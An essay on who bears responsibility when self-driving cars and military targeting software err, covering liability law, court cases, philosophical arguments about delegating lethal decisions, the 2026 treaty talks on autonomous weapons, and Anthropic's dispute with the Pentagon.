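Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility in advance for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly signals them to. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has been aiming to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

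This is close to what Champagne and Tonkens proposed, except that the company accepts responsibility in exchange for permission to operate rather than for prestige. No court has to identify a person who controlled the manoeuvre.

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers send the company a "notice of noncompliance", which the company has to report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The law sets no fine for a notice, so its effect depends on whether the department uses it to restrict the company's permit. Texas has a simpler rule, which treats the owner of the automated driving system as the driver under traffic law.

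In the best-known American verdict, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car did have a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter.

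Tesla says that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. According to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, the victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver about its safety. Both the driver and Tesla could be at fault. An essay from the Prindle Institute argues that a negligent driver can be blameworthy for a crash even if the car's designers share responsibility.

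As of November 9, 2026, Tesla was urging a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Three state attorneys general want the court to do so or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $172 million.

The jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, as the experiments would predict, but it was not lenient with Tesla. One verdict isn't enough to show how juries usually behave.

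Companies have rarely faced criminal charges over how their self-driving cars drive. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and the charge Cruise accepted was for a false report to NHTSA.

### Why the law seldom reaches a software fault in war

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether an officer or a program made the mistake. In that sense there is no responsibility gap, but victims can rarely enforce the state's responsibility themselves. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped make the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the law barred claims arising from combat, and no court decided whether the design of Aegis had contributed to the deaths. In 1996,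 as part of a settlement with Iran, the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. According to Just Security, it is unlikely to apply to Minab, because a commander would have to know of the violation or consciously disregard clear information about it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, uses that test for civilian superiors, but for military commanders it can be enough that they should have known. In both cases, a subordinate must have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. The US is not a party to the treaty.

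Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge could apply to an officer who should have rechecked the Minab record. It covers only uniformed personnel, so it excludes civilian analysts, the defence secretary and engineers at Palantir. It also requires evidence against a particular person, which is hard to find when everyone thought someone else was checking.

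States have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that duty applies to the Minab strike whatever part software played in it. A UN mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But the US is investigating itself, and relatives in Iran have no obvious way to make it publish its findings.

### Faster correction or hidden evidence

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the business groups has a financial interest in the question, argues that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

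In theory, large damages give a company more reason both to fix its system and to hide evidence. Suppose that hiding a crash log would cut the company's chance of losing a lawsuit from 80% to 20% (both percentages are invented). Hiding the log would then save about $26 million on average if losing costs $43 million, and about $146 million if losing costs $243 million. The larger sum also gives the company more reason to prevent the crash, but once the crash has happened, only the incentive to hide the log remains, unless the company expects to be caught.

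Lawsuits can also bring evidence into the open. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla said for years it didn't have key data from the car in the Benavides case, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. In another Florida lawsuit, which doesn't concern automated driving, a family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

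Some rules are designed to preserve companies' incentive to correct faults and weaken their incentive to hide them. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective, so a company can fix its software without giving them that evidence. Plaintiffs also can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its investigators. The British Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result.

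Removing liability altogether would probably not make organisations open about their mistakes. The Pentagon has much less to fear from lawsuits than Tesla does, and it still hasn't published its report on Minab.

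## Whether machines should be given the decision at all

Even when someone can be held responsible for a machine's mistake, people disagree about whether the machine should have been given the decision. Some would give machines the decision as soon as they harm fewer people than humans do. Others would never let a machine decide to kill, however accurate it became. Many governments and humanitarian groups would let machines make some of these decisions, but only where a person can understand, supervise and stop the machines.

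### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

The best-known argument for giving machines the decision early is about cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many more people would die on American roads if regulators kept driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good". RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the futures Kalra and Groves modelled.

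| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year they reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting to release self-driving cars leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them and in the near term in most.

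A simplified formula shows where the benefit comes from:

**lives saved per year = D × a × s**

Here D is the number of people who would die each year without driverless cars, a is the share of miles those cars drive, and s is how much safer they are than human drivers. If D is 40,000, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800. Almost all the benefit therefore comes decades after the first sales. The argument depends on early sales making the cars improve and spread sooner. RAND expected this because the software learns from experience, which small test fleets gather slowly.

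That assumption now looks too pessimistic about small fleets. No company sold driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo instead improved its software with a few thousand of its own cars and extensive simulation, and it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, a company can get close to RAND's "nearly perfect" without first selling mediocre cars to the public. But Waymo had to drive on public roads while its software was still making mistakes, which supports RAND's broader point.

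It would also be hard to tell when a car had become 10% safer. RAND had earlier estimated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. Showing half that improvement takes roughly four times the distance, or about 20 billion miles, which Waymo would need a century to drive at its recent pace. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to show that a car had passed such a threshold.

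Kalra was more cautious than the slogan. She warned that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the peer-reviewed report.

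### Does the argument carry over to weapons?

If autonomous weapons made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, delaying them could lead to more civilian deaths in the same way. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) claims there are "strong moral reasons" to keep developing them, and that any argument for a ban must outweigh them. Arkin's point that a robot doesn't need to shoot first is one such reason.

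The comparison with cars is imperfect because an army with better weapons may attack more often, whereas people need to get to work whether or not a machine drives them. If a new weapon halves the civilian harm from each attack but its owner attacks three times as often, total civilian harm rises by 50%.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) raises a similar worry about the decision to go to war in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, arguing that weapons that keep soldiers out of danger also make it politically easier to start a war. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a great advantage, so this objection would condemn almost all military technology. He is right that the problem isn't special to autonomy. But anyone who defends a weapon by the number of lives it saves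 must also consider the extra attacks it leads to.

The argument about learning also works poorly in war, because an army may never find out about a weapon's mistakes, and the weapon could keep repeating them. Without a known human error rate for strikes, nobody could say when a weapon had become 10% better than people.

### Asaro's duty not to delegate killing

Asaro separates two questions that the argument from saved lives runs together. One is whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well, which experiments might answer. The other is whether it ought to make them at all. He thinks a person must review any decision to use lethal force, even if the automated process is "measurably better than human performance". His argument goes roughly as follows:

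1. The law of war allows someone to kill only after considering whether the target is legitimate and whether the harm to others would be excessive.
2. This takes judgement, because the rules need interpretation. For example, civilians who help fighters lose their protection only if what they do is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.
3. Commanders can pass the authority to kill down to subordinates, but only to people who can be responsible for how they use it.
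4. A machine can't be responsible, so nobody can give it that authority.

He compares this with a court, where defendants have a right to question the rules and to appeal to the understanding of other people. Trial by a program would deny them that right, even if its verdicts were more accurate.

Asaro's principle also counts against nominal human approval. In his view, someone who rapidly approves a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

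If software became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would use it to advise them. This seems a good answer when there is time to take advice, but it may lead to more wrongful attacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software alone would wrongly attack in 20 cases out of 1,000, while officers advised by it would do so in 40 because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Asaro's principle requires accepting the 20 additional wrongful attacks, though people who live near the targets might prefer to let the software decide.

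### The argument from dignity

Others object that being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) collects several such claims. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity". The argument is that a person should at least consider whether someone ought to die before they are killed, whereas a weapon's software only checks whether sensor readings match a category.

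Critics of the dignity objection reply that people are already treated much worse in war. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in agony, and suggests that a precise machine that killed at once might be less degrading. Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes that the concept of dignity is ambiguous and that other weapons compromise it too. She recommends that opponents of autonomous weapons use several kinds of objection together rather than rely on dignity alone.

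The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes an odd consequence of the objection. Some armed aircraft could fly either under remote control or autonomously, so after a strike only the person who set the switch would know whether the victim's dignity had been violated. The article concedes that this does not refute the objection, because a peeping Tom violates someone's privacy even if nobody ever catches him.

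The critics are right that a victim may care more about dying slowly than about whether a person or a machine selected the target, but this shows only that dignity is one consideration among several. A slow death from a badly aimed shell can be worse than a quick one from an autonomous weapon, even if letting a machine select the target is a further wrong.

### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

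Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed a different objection in 2015, which Dombrovszki quotes. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He likes following orders, kills only legitimate targets and never uses disproportionate force, but he is unmoved by the suffering he causes. They argue that if sending him to war is troubling, so is sending a machine, which can't act for moral reasons either. They accept that a machine might do enough good to outweigh this objection, so they do not want an absolute ban.

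In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern with motives would favour machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further and prefers a weapon that can't have bad motives even to ordinary troops who will probably have good ones.

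Dombrovszki also doubts that each soldier needs the right intention. He thinks the requirement applies to the leaders who start a war and the commanders who give the orders. On that view, a commander with good reasons could use a machine that has none, just as he could use a soldier who thinks only about his pay.

Motives may matter most because they affect what people notice. A soldier who cares about the boy in his sights may wonder whether the boy is just carrying his father's rifle home, even though no rule requires him to. If people object to machines for this reason, their objection is about reliability, and a machine that detected such cases as often as a good soldier does would answer it. Anyone who would still object to a machine that behaved perfectly is objecting on principle, and no test could remove that objection.

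### A shell does not deliberate either

One objection to both the dignity argument and the argument about reasons is that armies already kill with shells and mines, which don't deliberate. A gunner may never see the people he kills. It seems odd to accept his shell but reject a weapon that at least checks what it is about to hit.

Skerker and colleagues reply that when a soldier fires a gun, "the soldier, not the gun, targets the combatant". On their account, people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to enemies who can understand the value of a life and have duties of their own. Those enemies can't transfer their permission to attack to a machine. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her financial records hasn't given him permission to send them to another firm.

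This explains the difference between a rifle and an autonomous weapon, at least for people who share the intuition behind it. One of the three writers admits that he doesn't find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. The reply is less convincing for artillery fired at a square on a map. The gunner chooses the area but not the individuals in it, as does a commander who activates an autonomous weapon there.

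Mines are the hardest case, because the victim sets off the weapon and nobody aims it at anyone. Asaro treats them as precursors of autonomous weapons, which is consistent with his principle. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept the more awkward result that a smart mine able to recognise civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine isn't, because only the smart mine selects its victims. They would weigh that objection against the lives the smart mine spared.

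It is right to compare a smart mine with an ordinary one, and the smart mine is surely the better of the two, since few people would want an army to use the ordinary one. So the argument from principle can be a reason to keep the choice of target with a person, but it is a poor reason to prefer a weapon that does not distinguish between targets.

### Delegation within limits

The third position accepts some delegation but tries to keep people in charge of it. For a weapon, a commander would need to understand in advance what kinds of target it might attack and where, and someone would have to monitor it and be able to stop it in time. This position would allow a ship's defensive gun, which the crew can switch off, much more readily than a drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link. Commanders can control such a drone only beforehand, by restricting its area, targets and flight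 time.

People can supervise a robotaxi fleet but not each manoeuvre. Cruise's remote staff, for instance, connected to its car too late to prevent the dragging. People can still suspend the service and change the software before the next crash. The case for limited delegation therefore relies heavily on the ability to find and remove faults.

Correctability is a real advantage of machines, because a company can use one death to improve every car it runs. But until it does, every car can make the same mistake. Suppose that human drivers cause one death a month in some rare situation, and that the driverless cars which replace them have a fault that causes four. (The numbers are invented.)

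| What the company does | Deaths before the fix | When human drivers would have caused as many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the fault after 3 months | 12 | After 1 year |
| Removes the fault after 1 year | 48 | After 4 years |
| Halves the death rate after 3 months | 12 | Never |

In the last row, even after the fix, the cars still cause two deaths a month, so they fall further behind human drivers every month. Waymo's repeated recalls suggest that this row deserves attention.

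Engineers also need time between mistakes to correct a machine. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists "operational failures cascading at machine speed" among the military worries about such weapons. If an army launches 500 of them in one night and all have the same fault, engineers can't learn from the first wrongful attack in time to prevent the other 499. Releasing a weapon in small numbers would help, but an army at war may want to use everything it has.

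### Those who die before the fix

People killed by a faulty machine did not agree to help improve it. In the documentation for their model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves ask how policymakers should trade smaller short-term risks for larger long-term gains. That trade is harder to accept for those who would die before the gains arrive.

Defenders of early release can reply that society already lets inexperienced teenagers drive, even though these teenagers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Drivers can't become experienced any other way. Nearly everyone who bears the risk from learners was once a learner too, or benefits from other people being able to drive.

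How strong the objection is depends on who faces more danger. If a driverless car is safer for everyone, including pedestrians and cyclists, each person has a reason to accept it before knowing who will be unlucky. A lower average death rate doesn't guarantee that everyone is safer. Imagine that deaths fall from 100 to 90, but 30 of the 90 are people who would have lived if humans had been driving. The cars have saved 40 people and killed 30 others. If most of the 40 were passengers and most of the 30 were pedestrians, the pedestrians could fairly complain that they had been put in more danger to make passengers safer.

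A sensible rule would therefore be to release a car only when it is unlikely to increase the risk for any large group of road users, rather than when it is slightly safer than human drivers on average. Using cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers in the hope that they will improve would be much harder to justify. The objection to doing this is stronger still with weapons, because civilians under attack benefit little from improvements made for a later campaign.

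### Why cars and weapons may deserve different answers

Dombrovszki thinks people judge self-driving cars and autonomous weapons by a double standard. Both can malfunction or be hacked, and both may leave nobody to blame. Yet philosophers tend to look for solutions to these problems in cars and treat them as reasons to ban weapons. He concludes that, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the two, people should accept both or reject both.

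Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suggested that autonomous cars differ from autonomous weapons because cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely have to make lethal decisions, while the weapons would make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that a weapon can also serve a good purpose in a just war, and that only the accidental deaths of non-combatants should count, since combatants are legitimate targets.

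His reply leaves out what happens when the machine works perfectly. A perfect driverless car kills nobody, so each improvement in reliability removes part of the moral problem. An autonomous weapon aimed at people still kills them when it works perfectly, so better engineering doesn't resolve the objection to a machine choosing whom to kill. A perfect missile-defence gun destroys missiles and need not kill anyone, so in this respect it is more like the car. This suggests that the important distinction is whether a machine selects people as targets.

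Driving and weapons targeting also differ in who benefits. A pedestrian who faces some risk from robotaxis may also ride in them, and faces less risk from drunk drivers if robotaxis replace those drivers. A civilian in a country under attack might benefit if the attacker's weapons made fewer mistakes, but has no say over their use and no share in the attacker's other gains.

Finally, outsiders can check much more of the evidence about robotaxis than about targeting software. Someone could reasonably require public evidence of fewer wrongful deaths before delegating either kind of decision to a machine, and by that same standard approve some robotaxis but no autonomous weapons that target people.

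### Present unreliability or principle

Better machines would answer some of these objections and leave others untouched.

| Objection | What it rests on | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines confuse civilians with combatants | Present unreliability | Independent tests in realistic conditions |
| Machines can't judge proportionality | Both | For some critics, judgements as good as a commander's; for Asaro, nothing |
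| Nobody is responsible for what the machine does | Mostly principle | A person or organisation that can fairly accept responsibility in advance |
| Death by machine violates dignity | Principle | No gain in accuracy |
| Machines can't act for the right reasons | Principle, although large benefits could outweigh it | A machine that understood moral reasons |
| Attacks and wars become easier to start | How people would use the weapons | Political restraint; better weapons could make this worse |
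| Every copy shares the same fault | Present unreliability | Gradual release and fixes that work, though some risk would remain |

People who object only because machines are unreliable should be willing to say what test result would change their minds, and those who object on principle should be willing to say how many additional deaths, if any, would be too many to justify keeping a person in charge.

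### Where states have drawn the line

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, was a chance to turn these arguments into law. The treaty's existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Most governments wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. At the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol within a year.

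The US and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a large majority. Human Rights Watch blames this rule for years of stalemate.

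The result was a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

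The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The first prohibition is mainly about reliability, since engineers might make a weapon predictable, but the second would apply however well the weapon worked. The two prohibitions would still allow defences against missiles, and the comparison with cars leads to roughly the same conclusion.

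The general law of war still applies to these weapons until states agree on more specific rules. But it gives commanders no standard for how much human control is enough, and armies will probably deploy more autonomous weapons during the two years of talks.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can restrict how its AI is used without waiting for a treaty. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, to allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

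Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception in a public statement that February. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but current AI models were not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. His position was much closer to the concern about present unreliability than to Asaro's principle, because enough evidence of reliability and proper oversight could in theory remove his objection.

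The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use the models for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But a company that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason to refuse a use in which those weaknesses could kill people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

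Anthropic's exception did not stop Claude from helping to prepare target lists, since people still approved the targets. The exception, like the proposed treaty, relied on that approval being a real decision. It also restricted only Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. OpenAI said it had similar limits, but a government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can usually look for another.
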